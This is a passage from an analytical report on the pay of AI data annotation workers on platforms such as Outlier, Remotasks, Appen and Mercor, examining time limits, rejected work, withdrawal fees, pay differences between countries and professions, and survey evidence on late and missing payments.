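| Half rate for the extra 10 minutes | $12.50 | $25 |
| No pay for the extra 10 minutes | $10 | $20 |
| Half the normal pay for the whole task | $5 | $10 |
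| The task expires and pays nothing | $0 | $0 |

*Surveillance at scale*, an October 2026 report by DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works, presents the findings of DiPLab's interviews with Outlier workers. Carrer's summary of the half-pay rule for overrunning Outlier's twenty-minute limits could match either the first or the third row of the table, which differ by $15 an hour.

Hourly pay suffers most when a task expires, because the worker can earn nothing for the time spent. This is especially harsh when the worker can't control how long the task will take. A former Outlier worker told CWA about a project that gave workers two hours per attempt to make an AI model fail. If the model didn't fail in that time, the worker earned nothing. An American teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document after the system flagged two issues. The teacher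 fixed one but couldn't fix the other, and stood to earn nothing for the task as time ran out.

A time limit can lower hourly pay even when it matches the average task time. Suppose half of the tasks take 10 minutes and half take 30, and a platform pays $30 an hour but stops paying at 20 minutes. The worker gets $5 for a short task and $10 for a long one, or $15 for 40 minutes of work, which is $22.50 an hour. A flat $10 per task would have paid the full $30 an hour, because the quick tasks would have made up for the slow ones. With a capped hourly rate, workers earn nothing extra for finishing early and are not paid for time over the limit, so their effective pay can fall below the advertised rate but not rise above it. It will fall furthest on projects where task times vary most, which are often those that need the most thought.

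Workers respond by avoiding slow tasks. More than 60% of the American respondents skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time allowed was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping still takes time, since a worker has to read at least part of a task to see that it will take too long. Workers who rush instead risk a rejection. A former Outlier worker told CWA about projects where tasks were supposed to average five minutes, but some contained the equivalent of an essay to read, grade and comment on.

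There is a good argument for limiting paid time. If a platform paid for every recorded minute, people could leave the timer running while they made lunch, and honest workers would look slow and expensive relative to a client's budget. A limit is a simple way to discourage padded hours when a platform can't see what someone is doing.

Popular AI reports that under an Outlier notice from August 2026, monitored projects may capture an image of the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes record video. Scale AI told Reuters that its monitoring and identity checks help prevent fraud and ensure accurate payments. If so, the company should be able to tell whether someone is reading a long document or has left the room, and pay for the extra reading time. Under the notice, Outlier can also use these images to withhold pay, in severe cases potentially after a single capture. Workers can refuse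 the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

### Rejected work

A rejected task reduces a worker's earnings but not the hours worked. Someone who completes ten $5 tasks in five hours earns $10 an hour. If the platform rejects one and pays nothing for it, that falls to $9. If the platform lets the worker redo the task, and this takes another half hour, the worker recovers the $5 but the hourly rate rises only to $9.09.

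Disputing the rejection can lower hourly pay further. If this worker spends an hour on messages to support and wins, they have $50 for six hours, or $8.33 an hour. A sensible worker would let the $5 go and do another task. Platforms' records of pay disputes will therefore miss many small losses, including ones where workers know they were right.

Only 14% of the American respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One person who worked on several platforms told CWA that tasks could be rejected without explanation, which left no way to improve. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer without that background had marked their answers down. Rather than deal with an appeal, managers often preferred to tell workers to raise their average by submitting more good tasks.

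The advice to do more tasks may help a worker's rating, since one unfair mark matters less among many fair ones. But it doesn't recover pay already lost on the disputed task, and the same reviewers judge the additional tasks.

None of this shows how often platforms reject work unfairly. Clients need reviewers, and some rejected answers are careless or come from a chatbot. But the reason for a rejection doesn't change the calculation of effective hourly pay, because the worker spent the same hours either way.

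### Withdrawal and currency fees

Fees usually reduce earnings less than unpaid time does, but fixed fees take a larger share from people who earn little. For example, a hypothetical fixed fee of $2 per withdrawal would take 20% of a $10 payout but only 2% of a $100 one. A percentage charge, such as the margin on a currency conversion, takes the same share from everyone. Actual charges vary by provider and country.

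A worker can pay less in fixed fees by withdrawing less often, but then more of their money is still in the account if the platform suspends it. One worker told CWA about a colleague who lost access to an account holding close to $1,000 and regained it two years later. Waiting for a larger payout makes sense for workers who trust the platform, while others are probably better off accepting the fee.

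Minimum withdrawals can reduce effective pay more than fees do. The Venezuelan family Posada describes, for example, could no longer reach the minimum on Hive. A dashboard may show a balance below the minimum as earnings, but the worker has not received the money, so their effective hourly pay for that week is zero.

### What Outlier workers earn in Europe

According to Carrer in *Surveillance at scale*, the European Outlier workers DiPLab interviewed averaged about 1,200 euros a month, 30% less than the cost of living. Most had university degrees and lived in expensive countries. They remembered social media recruitment campaigns that promised up to $30 or $40 an hour.

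The monthly average can't show whether those promises were false, because Carrer's summary doesn't give the hours worked. Someone who earns 1,200 euros in 160 hours makes 7.50 euros an hour, which is a poor wage in most of western Europe, and would benefit most from a higher rate. If the same amount took 40 hours, the pay is 30 euros an hour and the worker needs steadier tasks more than a higher rate. The summary also doesn't make clear whether the 1,200 euros came from Outlier alone or included other work, so the figure can't serve as an estimate of Outlier pay.

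*AI Workers' rights litigation*, by Le Bonniec and Casilli, describes what appears to be the same interview project, run by DiPLab, Reversing.Works and the French legal group Intérêt à Agir. The three groups intended from the start to use the findings in strategic litigation. They planned 30 interviews with people in 12 EU countries who trained AI on a single, unnamed platform, and collected more than 50 internal training documents. noyb filed its privacy complaints jointly with the three groups twelve days after the report came out.

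Researchers preparing a case have good reason to look for people with grievances, so this sample could easily understate average earnings. With about three interviews per country, one very high or very low earner could also change a national figure a lot. The findings about rules are more reliable because a time limit applies to everyone on a project, and a few consistent accounts, checked against training documents, can establish that it exists. Scale AI told The Register that the report's claims were unfounded and inaccurate, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). The denial was general and included no pay figures that could settle the matter.

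One worker, whom Carrer calls Clara, was on Outlier for two years. When she started, she was a student with no other job, was moving house and needed money for rent. She finished each task as fast as she could and started the next immediately, because otherwise other people would take the work. The platform advertised flexible hours with no minimum, and Clara could stop whenever she liked, but she would lose tasks she needed.

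Three other Outlier workers gave AlgorithmWatch estimates of their hourly pay after counting all unpaid work. One in Portugal estimated around $4, one in the United States less than $5, and one in Germany $7. All three would be below the local minimum wage. These are rough guesses from three of the more than 50 people the reporters interviewed about Outlier and its competitors. At $10 an hour, the lowest rate Outlier quotes, a worker would have to spend six of every ten hours unpaid to end up with $4. That is far more than John's quarter, though it could happen to someone who waits for tasks all evening. The reporters don't break down the hours behind the estimates. The California lawsuits against Scale AI include similar complaints about unpaid time.

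### The estimate that a third of the time is unpaid

AlgorithmWatch also quotes a much broader estimate, in which workers averaged 22.7 hours a week on a platform. Of these hours, 14.8 were paid and 7.8 (about 34%) were unpaid; the total differs slightly because of rounding. If the same share of hours were unpaid for someone on $15 an hour, they would effectively earn about $9.90 an hour.

It is unclear whether these numbers apply to annotators. AlgorithmWatch attributes them only to "a 2022 study" that interviewed workers in the Global South, and does not give the study's authors, its sample size, the platforms it covered or the kind of work people did. The kind of work matters because online platforms also serve translators, designers and other freelancers, who may spend hours writing pitches to clients. Annotators rarely pitch, but they wait for tasks and take tests. Both groups could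 go unpaid for a third of their time for different reasons, and paying for waiting time would help only the annotators.

The estimate amounts to about 32 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, which is at least plausible. John had 20 unpaid minutes per paid hour, the same as the average in the International Labour Organization's 2018 survey of online task workers. In the American illustration, eight hours of waiting and 29 paid hours work out to 17 unpaid minutes per paid hour, not counting any unpaid training or tests.

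The 34% is also weighted by hours, so someone who spends 50 hours a week on a platform has ten times as much influence on it as someone who spends five. A newcomer who takes three tests and then gets two hours of work may have a far higher unpaid share but hardly affects the average. People who gave up before earning anything may not be included.

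## What annotators earn in different countries and kinds of work

Annotation pay ranges from a cent or less per task to an advertised $300 an hour for some professionals in the United States. Few of the figures in between are directly comparable, because some are what one person received, others are a company's own average, and many are only advertised rates. Local wages also vary, so 90 cents an hour can be more than most jobs pay in one country and far below the legal minimum in another.

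### Hourly pay on Remotasks Plus

The most complete pay records come from Venezuela, though they are more than five years old. In March 2020 Scale AI launched Remotasks Plus there, an invitation-only programme that promised training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses instead of the usual piece rates. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analysed data supplied by Remotasks on the hours, work quality, bonuses and payments of every Venezuelan participant until the programme closed in April 2021. They also interviewed former participants.

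Nobody had to volunteer to be in these records, so they avoid the main weakness of a survey. But they include only the hours that Remotasks counted, and participants told MIT Technology Review that the platform undercounted their hours. If so, actual hourly pay was lower than the records show.

Hourly pay attracted people, and the workforce grew steadily through 2020. Many participants turned a side income into their main one. The work also became more concentrated. A few people did most of it while the majority put in limited time, so an average over all participants would describe hardly any of them.

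Pay followed time more closely than output. Bonuses were only weakly correlated with performance, but the quality scores were unreliable, so a bonus can look arbitrary either because managers ignored good work or because the scores did not reflect it. Participants could not tell which it was either, since Posada and colleagues found that the criteria for bonuses, sanctions and extra hours were unclear.

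A few months in, Remotasks also capped paid time at 60 hours a week, according to MIT Technology Review. Someone who worked 70 hours therefore earned a seventh less per hour worked.

In principle, a minimum hourly wage protects workers' earnings when tasks are slow, unlike piece rates. Workers in Venezuela had such a minimum, but the company could still keep pay low because many people were ready to replace anyone who complained. The researchers doubt that hourly pay helps much without clear rules and a way to hold the platform to them.

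### Venezuelan pay after the programme

Scale AI cut the bonuses at the start of 2021. In April it closed the programme and moved everyone back to the standard Remotasks platform, telling them on Discord that the experiment was over. Participation had already dropped that year, partly because of worsening conditions, according to Posada and colleagues.

In 2022 a Scale AI executive told MIT Technology Review that workers in Venezuela earned a little more than 90 cents an hour on average. The magazine's reporter opened an account in Venezuela, spent two hours on a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at a cent each, and earned 11 cents. Her result suggests how little a person might earn before giving up, but it doesn't disprove the company's average, because beginners are slow.

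Scale AI's average of 90 cents an hour was good pay by Venezuelan standards. A Venezuelan annotator quoted in Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) said that the usual salary was $30 a month when he did the work, and that he could earn that much in a day from tasks paying 50 cents to $1 each. At 90 cents an hour, 160 hours of work would bring in about $144, nearly five times the usual monthly salary.

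All of these figures are old, and no company has published a newer average for Venezuela. Later research does show that many Venezuelan workers depend on this income. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which compares Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, found that data work was the main source of income for three-quarters of its Venezuelan participants, who spent most of the money on necessities. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the same share and adds that Venezuelans often work full time, some starting very early to match American business hours.

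Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, the Appen worker from Venezuela, averaged $70 a week on Appen at best after she moved to Colombia. By 2022 she earned $6 to $8 in some weeks, though an occasional task paid $300 in a few hours. In June 2023 she was making $200 to $300 a month from Appen and similar sites, close to a Colombian minimum wage of $209, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*, which summarises an El País article.

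AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Fuentes was earning 5 to 25 cents a task across five platforms. At those rates, she would need to complete between 836 and 4,180 tasks to earn the 2023 minimum wage. In Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, workers and researchers said that generative AI had made such work scarcer and worse paid. Fuentes can't represent the hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans who have done this work, but her income varied so much that a single monthly figure would mean little for anyone in her position.

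### A survey of 30 Latin American annotators

Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 Latin American annotators who worked on platforms including Remotasks, Outlier, Appen and Telus. Between May and August 2025, she recruited and surveyed them through Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics, and WhatsApp and Signal groups in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela, using snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know. Mushro has inside knowledge of the trade through her affiliation with Sapien AI, an annotation company, but it competes with the platforms she criticises.

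The "triple burden" of her title is unpaid care work, a household short of money, and irregular platform work. She describes a 34-year-old mother of two in Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. because all the tasks may be gone if she is 15 minutes late. The woman checks the dashboard for the rest of the day while looking after her child and her elderly mother.

The women in the survey most often complained of low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by infrequent work, difficulty managing their time, anxiety and long hours of sitting. Several reported no discrimination against women. Mushro argues that care work still disadvantages them. Piece rates could plausibly contribute to this, because even if a man and a woman get the same 20 cents for a task, whoever is bathing a parent when the tasks appear earns nothing.

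However, the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, a note on people who do small online tasks, found that gender had no significant effect on earnings on one of the largest platforms. Tasks there range from tagging images to liking social media posts, and workers typically spend less than 10 hours a week on the platform. Care work could matter much more to someone who needs 40 hours of work a week.

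Mushro reports that 68.8% of respondents were women, 71.4% had two or more jobs, and half were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The first two percentages can't be shares of all 30 people. With at most 30 respondents, 68.8% must mean 11 women among 16 people who answered, while 71.4% requires 7, 14, 21 or 28 answers. Even if 28 people answered the question about jobs and were a random sample, the true share with two or more jobs could easily be anywhere from 53% to 85%.

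The respondents were not a random sample, either. Nearly all those recruited through Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics were men, so the share of women depended heavily on how many answers came from the chat groups. Mushro acknowledges that the survey favoured people who had reliable internet and electricity and were willing to talk about their conditions. The survey shows what some women find hard about the work, but it can't show how many do, or how much less they earn than men.

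The paper also probably misstates Venezuela's minimum wage, which it gives as $2.40 an hour. That would come to $384 for 160 hours of work, but one annotator there recalled salaries of $30 a month. The $2.40 looks like a monthly amount. If so, pay of 90 cents an hour was well above the legal minimum, rather than far below it as the paper's figure implies.

In a much larger survey of the region, ILO (2025) asked more than 1,000 people in 21 Latin American and Caribbean countries about their income, conditions and reasons for working. The survey covers web-based platforms in general, however, so its averages can't simply replace those of a survey limited to annotators.

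### Kenya, the Philippines and India

Critics of pay in Kenya most often cite a 2023 comparison with American pay. American contractors earned about $15 an hour on tasks that supported the development of ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work for the same company earned less than $2, according to figures GIZ collected from press reports. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reported from Nairobi that data labellers often earn a few dollars a day.

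Appen cited a statutory minimum wage of $0.73 an hour for Kenya, which comes to $5.84 for an eight-hour day. Appen's own minimum of $2.00 an hour would bring that to $16, but a worker who found only two hours of tasks would earn $4 at that rate. Koebler's figure and Appen's could therefore both be right, if most of the shortfall comes from a lack of tasks.

Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. But AFP also reported that Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours, which Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's 800-member Data Labelers Association, compared to "modern slavery". One cent for even an hour's work would contradict Scale AI's statement in any country. Such tasks may be rare or mispriced, and Remotasks has left Kenya, but an average rate would not reveal them.

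Most of the detailed evidence for the Philippines is from 2023, when Remotasks workers told Tan and Cabato that they often earned less than the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day. Recent adverts offer much higher pay, but for careful writing in Tagalog rather than the image labelling those workers did, so they don't show that the same workers now earn more. OpenTrain's *Filipino Tagalog Language Review Specialist*, from July 2026, offers people in the Philippines $20 an hour for at least 20 hours a week. An older Outlier advert for Tagalog writers starts at $7.50 an hour, which is about the minimum wage for a day.

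Pay also varies within India. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Outlier worker who lost a balance of $20 to $30 when the platform suspended the account was in India and had worked about 15 hours to earn that money. The balance would have come to $1.33 to $2.00 an hour. In *Bring Your Voice to AI Training*, Outlier offers Telugu speakers in India up to $7.50 an hour.

Some Indian annotators may earn much more. Karya, which gives low-income people in rural India data tasks to do on smartphones, says it pays the equivalent of 20 times the minimum wage. The World Bank repeated the claim in its note, relying on Karya's website as of March 2024. Karya had reached 35,000 people since 2017, a small number for this industry. A high hourly rate also adds little to someone's yearly income if the tasks last only a few days.

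The same note says that people doing small online tasks in poorer countries "could earn more than the statutory minimum wage". It draws on public worker profiles and a survey of over a thousand people, which its researchers posted in English as a paid task on the platform. Most respondents got less than a quarter of their monthly income from such tasks. Workers can therefore be paid at a rate above the minimum wage and still earn very little, so anyone who relies on annotation for all their income also needs enough hours.

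### Advertised rates for experts

Advertised rates can be much higher for lawyers, doctors and programmers. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs compared roles open to US residents across ten kinds of work. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform's median rate was 4.35 times the worst-paying platform's. In law, medicine and finance, the ratio was 12.5.

The site also breaks the figures down by profession. These figures aren't labeled as US-only, so some of the differences between professions may come from hiring in countries where pay is lower.

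| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

A nurse on $37 could not necessarily earn $180 by changing platforms, because medical work on one platform may require surgeons while on another it involves checking simple health questions. Comparing the highest rate with the lowest also exaggerates the ordinary differences between platforms, because each platform added to the comparison can only widen the gap. These are also advertised rates from a job board, which benefits when high figures attract visitors.

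Some of the platforms' own adverts offer pay in the same range. Outlier's *Coding Expertise for AI Training* offered programmers in Germany $50 an hour in May 2025. An Outlier advert on an American university's careers site in May 2024 offered up to $30 for technical writing. On the job board, Mercor's median for red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into unsafe answers) is $50, and a recruiter for Mercor has promised copywriters $45 or more. None of this evidence shows whether the highest figures, such as Surge AI's $300, are accurate, and the 2024 rate may have changed.

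Adverts can also offer much less than press reports suggest. AFP wrote in 2025 that Outlier listed work for experts in biology, the Malay language and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour. But Outlier's advert *Fluent in Malay?* offers people in Malaysia up to $11 an hour. A Malaysian who read only the news report would expect about three to five times that much, though AFP may have seen a more specialised role or one in another country.

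Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. That averages about $930 a week each, equivalent to 19 hours at $50 an hour. A few thousand highly paid specialists could raise this average well above what most contractors get. The total still makes Mercor's typical rates more believable, because the company couldn't spend that much if its well-paid roles existed only in adverts.

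### How suddenly expert projects end

A good hourly rate may last only a few days. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a writer it calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to automation when she saw an advert offering $45. She joined a Mercor project that paid well and was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

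Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next project had less work, and workers rushed to claim each batch before it ran out. The third was almost identical to the first, except that she also had to find requests the model couldn't handle, in the same time as before. It paid $8 an hour less, a cut of 18% if she had started at $45.

Almost everyone interviewed described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. A retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If a task still took her eight hours and Mercor paid only for the time allowed, she would earn 44% of her advertised rate. Chris, a television writer, would turn off the time-tracking software and keep working unpaid so that he looked faster. This lowered his effective hourly pay, but Mercor's records would show him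 working efficiently at his full rate.

The interviewees may not be typical of Mercor's 30,000 contractors, and several enjoyed their early projects. Projects also end for ordinary reasons, such as a client changing its mind or a developer needing no more examples once its model has learned from the ones it bought. But a lawyer in private practice can charge for short notice and empty weeks, while a platform contractor's hourly rate has to cover both. Someone who earns $90 an hour for 20 weeks and nothing for the rest of the year makes the same as someone who earns about $35 an hour for all 52 weeks, if they work the same weekly hours.

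### Whether rates follow local wages

Platforms have given different accounts of how location affects pay. In 2022, Appen's chief technology officer told MIT Technology Review that the company adjusts its pay per task to the minimum wage where the worker lives. In the same article, a Scale AI executive said that Remotasks set payments "on a project basis, not a geographical basis". But a year later, Scale AI said it took local living costs into account.

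Scale AI's statements may be compatible, because a project can be open to only one country. The company could pay one rate to everyone on a project for Telugu speakers in India and three times that rate to everyone on a German project. Pay would then be uniform within each project but, from the workers' point of view, would still depend on location.

Outlier's adverts show large differences in pay. Besides those for the Telugu and Malay roles, they include *Earn Up to $7.50/hr Speaking Indonesian*, *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?* and *AI Training for German Writers* (2024).

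| Outlier role | Where workers can live | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | India | Up to $7.50 |
| Indonesian | Indonesia | Up to $7.50 |
| Malay | Malaysia | Up to $11 |
| Mandarin | Not stated | Up to $20 |
| German writing (2024) | Anywhere, preferably Germany or the US | $22.50 to $29 |

The order roughly matches how rich the countries are, which supports the claim that rates follow local wages. AlgorithmWatch also reports that Outlier pays what is customary in each country. The adverts only promise "up to" these rates, so actual pay may be much lower. Those for Telugu and Indonesian speakers say that most people work 5 to 10 hours a week, which would earn them $37.50 to $75 a week at the top rate.

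Pay rates don't seem to be proportional to minimum wages. The American federal minimum of $7.25 an hour is about six to ten times the 2023 Philippine minimum, assuming an eight-hour day. But Outlier's $30 rate for technical writers in the United States was only four times its starting rate for Tagalog. Filipinos on the Tagalog rate would earn less than the Americans, but more relative to local wages.

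The type of work can also matter more than location. OpenTrain offered Tagalog reviewers in the Philippines $20 an hour, while TELUS Digital's *Personalized Internet Assessor*, an advert on an American university's site, offered Spanish speakers $14 an hour to rate search results. Outlier's German writing role was open to people anywhere in the world, so the pay reflected the language at least as much as the location. A fluent German speaker in Nairobi could apply, though there are few of them, and Outlier preferred applicants in Germany or the United States.

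Even speakers of the same language may get different rates. According to Mushro, Spanish recordings from Spain can pay more than three times as much as those from Latin America because customers prefer European Spanish. The gap is partly a matter of demand, since recordings in different accents are different products, but customers with more money also decide which accent is worth more.

### Why the same task pays less in some countries

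The simplest explanation is that platforms pay what people will accept. Suppose a client pays $20 for an hour of image labelling that someone in Ohio would do for $15 and someone in Nairobi for $2. The platform keeps $5 if it hires the American and $18 if it hires the Kenyan. If competition between platforms then pushes the client's price down, the client gets most of the saving. GIZ calls this labour arbitrage and argues that it is one of the two main ways AI companies profit from data work.

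Pay differences between countries last only if workers can't switch to the higher rate. Scale AI's rule that a person may work from only one "Primary Country" helps keep the rates apart, as do ID and phone checks. These restrictions also make European and American accounts valuable, which led to a black market in rented accounts, according to AlgorithmWatch. Platforms then have to spend money catching people who pretend to live somewhere else.

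Workers in several countries can also compete for the same tasks. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025), a study of Spanish-speaking data workers, found that this competition drives pay down. In early 2022, North African workers on Remotasks said that the company had cut their pay by more than a third within months. Scale AI replied that it had adjusted the project's pay to match the average for similar projects.

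Workers who accept lower pay don't always get more work. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), which covers Europe, Africa and Latin America, found that one platform had limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects. Clients thought their work was poor. The researchers blamed the quality problems mostly on power cuts, slow internet and old computers, and concluded that clients and platforms used the perceived poor quality to exclude some workers and pay the rest less.

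There is a serious case for local rates. Rent and food cost far less in Nairobi than in San Francisco, so equal pay in dollars would give workers in the two cities very different standards of living. A single worldwide rate of $2 an hour would also attract hardly anyone in rich countries, while at $15 many clients might stop hiring in poorer countries, where slow internet and unfamiliar accents already count against workers.

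However, the client gets the same labelled image wherever the worker lives. Workers also pay world prices for some things, especially computers, which limit the tasks they can do. Fuentes had to buy a more powerful laptop before she could label 3D images for self-driving cars. The argument that jobs would disappear if pay rose is weaker for work that depends on local knowledge, because a client who needs natural Telugu can't simply move the work to a country where few people speak it. Platforms could raise rates for this work with less risk of losing it to another country, though they would still compete with one another for clients.

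Local minimum wages are also a poor guide to fair pay where a currency has collapsed. A Venezuelan salary of $30 for a 160-hour month is about 19 cents an hour. A platform that paid 20 cents an hour could truthfully claim to beat local wages, but a family living on annotation would still struggle to buy food.

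## How often pay is late or missing

Scale AI and Appen don't appear to publish the share of their payments that arrive late or never arrive, and outsiders can't see enough payments to work it out. Researchers instead measure the share of workers affected, usually by asking them whether they have ever had a problem getting paid. About three in ten workers say they have gone unpaid for work, but the share of payments that fail may be different.

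Non-payment here means that money for completed work never arrives. Time spent looking for tasks or taking tests does not count as non-payment or late payment. In a Fairwork survey (2023), 250 people on five platforms for small online tasks said these activities took up 27% of their hours, but the platforms had never agreed to pay for most of that time.

### Fairwork's 2025 survey

The broadest recent figures come from the survey behind Fairwork's 2025 platform ratings. Between February 2024 and January 2025, Fairwork collected usable answers from 776 workers on 16 platforms, living in 100 countries. Of these workers, 31.2% said they had experienced non-payment and 38% late payment. Only 35% felt secure about their platform earnings all or most of the time.

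Fairwork adds that 10% called late payment a constant problem, but doesn't make clear whether that means 10% of everyone surveyed (about 78 people) or of those who had been paid late (about 30). The figures for late payment and non-payment can't be added together, because many people have probably had both. The share who have had at least one could be anywhere from 38% to 69%.

The security figure is weaker evidence about payment. Fairwork presents it as a result of late and missing pay, but workers who are paid on time can still feel insecure if there may be no tasks next week.

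None of these figures is specific to annotators. The report gives payment figures only for its whole sample, which covers 16 platforms, including two translation companies and freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr and Upwork. Five of the platforms (Appen, Remotasks, Clickworker, Microworkers and Amazon Mechanical Turk) mainly offer small data tasks. Fairwork took no more than 70 people from each global platform, so at most 350 of the 776 people surveyed came from these five. About 242 people in the whole sample reported non-payment, but the survey doesn't show how many of them worked on the five data platforms. The number could be anywhere from none to all 242, which would be at least 69% of the people surveyed there, though neither extreme is likely.

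Non-payment may also mean different things on different kinds of platform. Mahmoud, an Egyptian student who translates and builds websites through the marketplace Elharefa and similar sites, told Fairwork that some clients disappear without paying. Annotators on Remotasks never deal with the client, so a missing payment there is usually between the worker and the platform. A Mechanical Turk worker in Nigeria complained of receiving gift cards, which can't be used to pay rent, instead of money in a bank account.

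Fairwork's recruitment methods could bias the figures in either direction. It paid respondents at least the British minimum wage, which gave people without a grievance a reason to answer. For 11 of the platforms, it recruited everyone through the platform itself, which left out people with closed accounts. It also excluded anyone with less than a month's experience. For three other platforms, it recruited in social media groups or official forums, where people with payment problems may be more likely to gather. Fairwork says it did not try to build a representative sample.

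When someone took the survey could also affect their answer. Appen moved its workers to CrowdGen in the middle of the survey period. Alejandra, the Appen worker in Peru, said her payments had never been late until the move, after which she waited two weeks for overdue money. She would have reported no late payments if she had taken the survey in June 2024, but would have been among the 38% if she had taken it in December.

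### The 2022 figure

In an earlier round, Fairwork (2022) surveyed 613 people in 84 countries between January and July 2022 and found that 186 of them (30.3%) had not been paid for a task they had completed. The 2025 figure is less than one percentage point higher, a difference that could easily be chance even if both samples had been random. The two surveys therefore provide no evidence that non-payment has become more or less common.

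They also covered different platforms. Twelve appear in both rounds, but Fairwork dropped three after 2022, including the design site 99designs, and had added four by 2025. The change may matter because some design work is done through contests that pay only the winner. A designer who lost a contest could reasonably have told Fairwork that they had completed a task without pay, even though the site had followed its rules.

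Fairwork's 2023 report also says that "around a third" of respondents had gone unpaid for a completed task, but gives no count. The 2022 report contains the same sentence, so the 2023 figure may repeat the older result and is risky to treat as a third survey that confirms the other two.

The 2022 figure was that 30% of the people surveyed had at some point completed a task without being paid. The university's own publicity made this sound more alarming. Oxford Internet Institute's *New Fairwork study exposes the precarious working conditions of online work platforms* gives the survey finding lower down, but opens by saying that nearly a third of online platform workers "aren't being paid for completed tasks". A reader could easily take this to mean that a third of all such workers are currently working for nothing.

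Workers' answers also depend heavily on how a researcher words the question. Isabella, an illustrator in Spain who uses Fiverr, told Fairwork in 2023 that she had never had a problem getting paid. In the same account, she described a customer who approved a finished piece, then refused to pay and kept it. She would probably answer no if asked whether she had had trouble getting paid, and yes if asked whether she had ever done a job for nothing.

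### What Fairwork's payment test measures

Besides surveying workers, Fairwork tests whether each platform's rules guarantee payment "on time and for all completed work". To earn the point for this in 2025, a platform had to give clients no way to avoid paying and ensure that payments arrived within an agreed time. It also had to let workers choose to be paid in a recognised national currency and withdraw their money regularly, without an unreasonable minimum.

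A platform must meet all four requirements to earn the point, so one that always pays on the promised day could still fail because its withdrawal minimum is too high. As with Fairwork's other points, a platform may also lack this one only because it supplied too little evidence.

Appen and Remotasks did not get this point in any of the last three rounds. The table shows how many platforms did, and the two companies' total scores out of ten.

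| Round | Platforms that met the payment test | Appen's total | Remotasks' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 of 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 of 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 7 of 16 | 3 | 2 |

The rise from four platforms to seven does not show that workers are now paid more reliably, because Fairwork revised its standards in 2024 and the mix of platforms changed. Of the five platforms that specialise in small data tasks, none passed in 2022, and only Clickworker passed in 2023 and 2025.

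Passing the test doesn't prove that a platform pays reliably either. The seven that passed in 2025 use escrow, where the client deposits the money before work starts. This helps if a client disappears, but the worker can still lose pay if the platform sides with the client in a dispute. Elharefa earned its point after rewriting its terms, and Fairwork says someone still needs to check whether they work in practice.

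Escrow also suits a marketplace better than a company like Scale AI, which pays the workers and sells the finished data itself. Such a company could instead promise to pay for every task a worker completes in good faith, whatever its customer thinks of the result. It controls both the review and the payment, so it should be able to show that it keeps this promise more easily than a marketplace could.

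A payment can also meet the test's time condition and still be very slow. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) quotes a worker who reaches Microsoft's task system, UHRS, through Clickworker. Clickworker holds the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and the worker then has to wait until the start of the next month to get it onto a card, so the whole process could take about 70 days. If those are the agreed terms, the payment isn't late, but the wait may be just as hard on a worker who needs the money for food.

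The Egyptian survey reports that 120 people used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get money that platforms owed them. Ordinary payout routes therefore fail a substantial number of Egyptians. The survey doesn't report how many people answered that question, though several others drew between 600 and 950 answers. It also has no figure for the share of workers who have been paid late, and some of the 120 may have received all their money on time through the intermediaries.

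The survey's figures on changes in income also don't distinguish a lack of work from late pay. Raymond and colleagues compared earnings over three months and counted any missing month as zero. The largest group had extremely unstable earnings, but some of those people may have had no work in one month, while others may have worked steadily and received two months' pay at once.

Appen also employs about 1,400 data workers on a fixed monthly salary at its office in Imus, near Manila. In a separate assessment, Fairwork (2025) concluded from documents, 14 interviews and survey answers from 129 workers that these employees were "generally" paid on time and in full. It gave Appen a point for this and for meeting the minimum wage.

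So Appen can pay data workers reliably when it employs them. But a monthly salary is easier to get right than thousands of small payments, because the amount is known in advance and a rejected label doesn't change it. Appen's managers also emailed staff the invitation to take part, so some people may have been careful about what they wrote, even though Fairwork kept the answers confidential.

### Remotasks in the Philippines and Kenya

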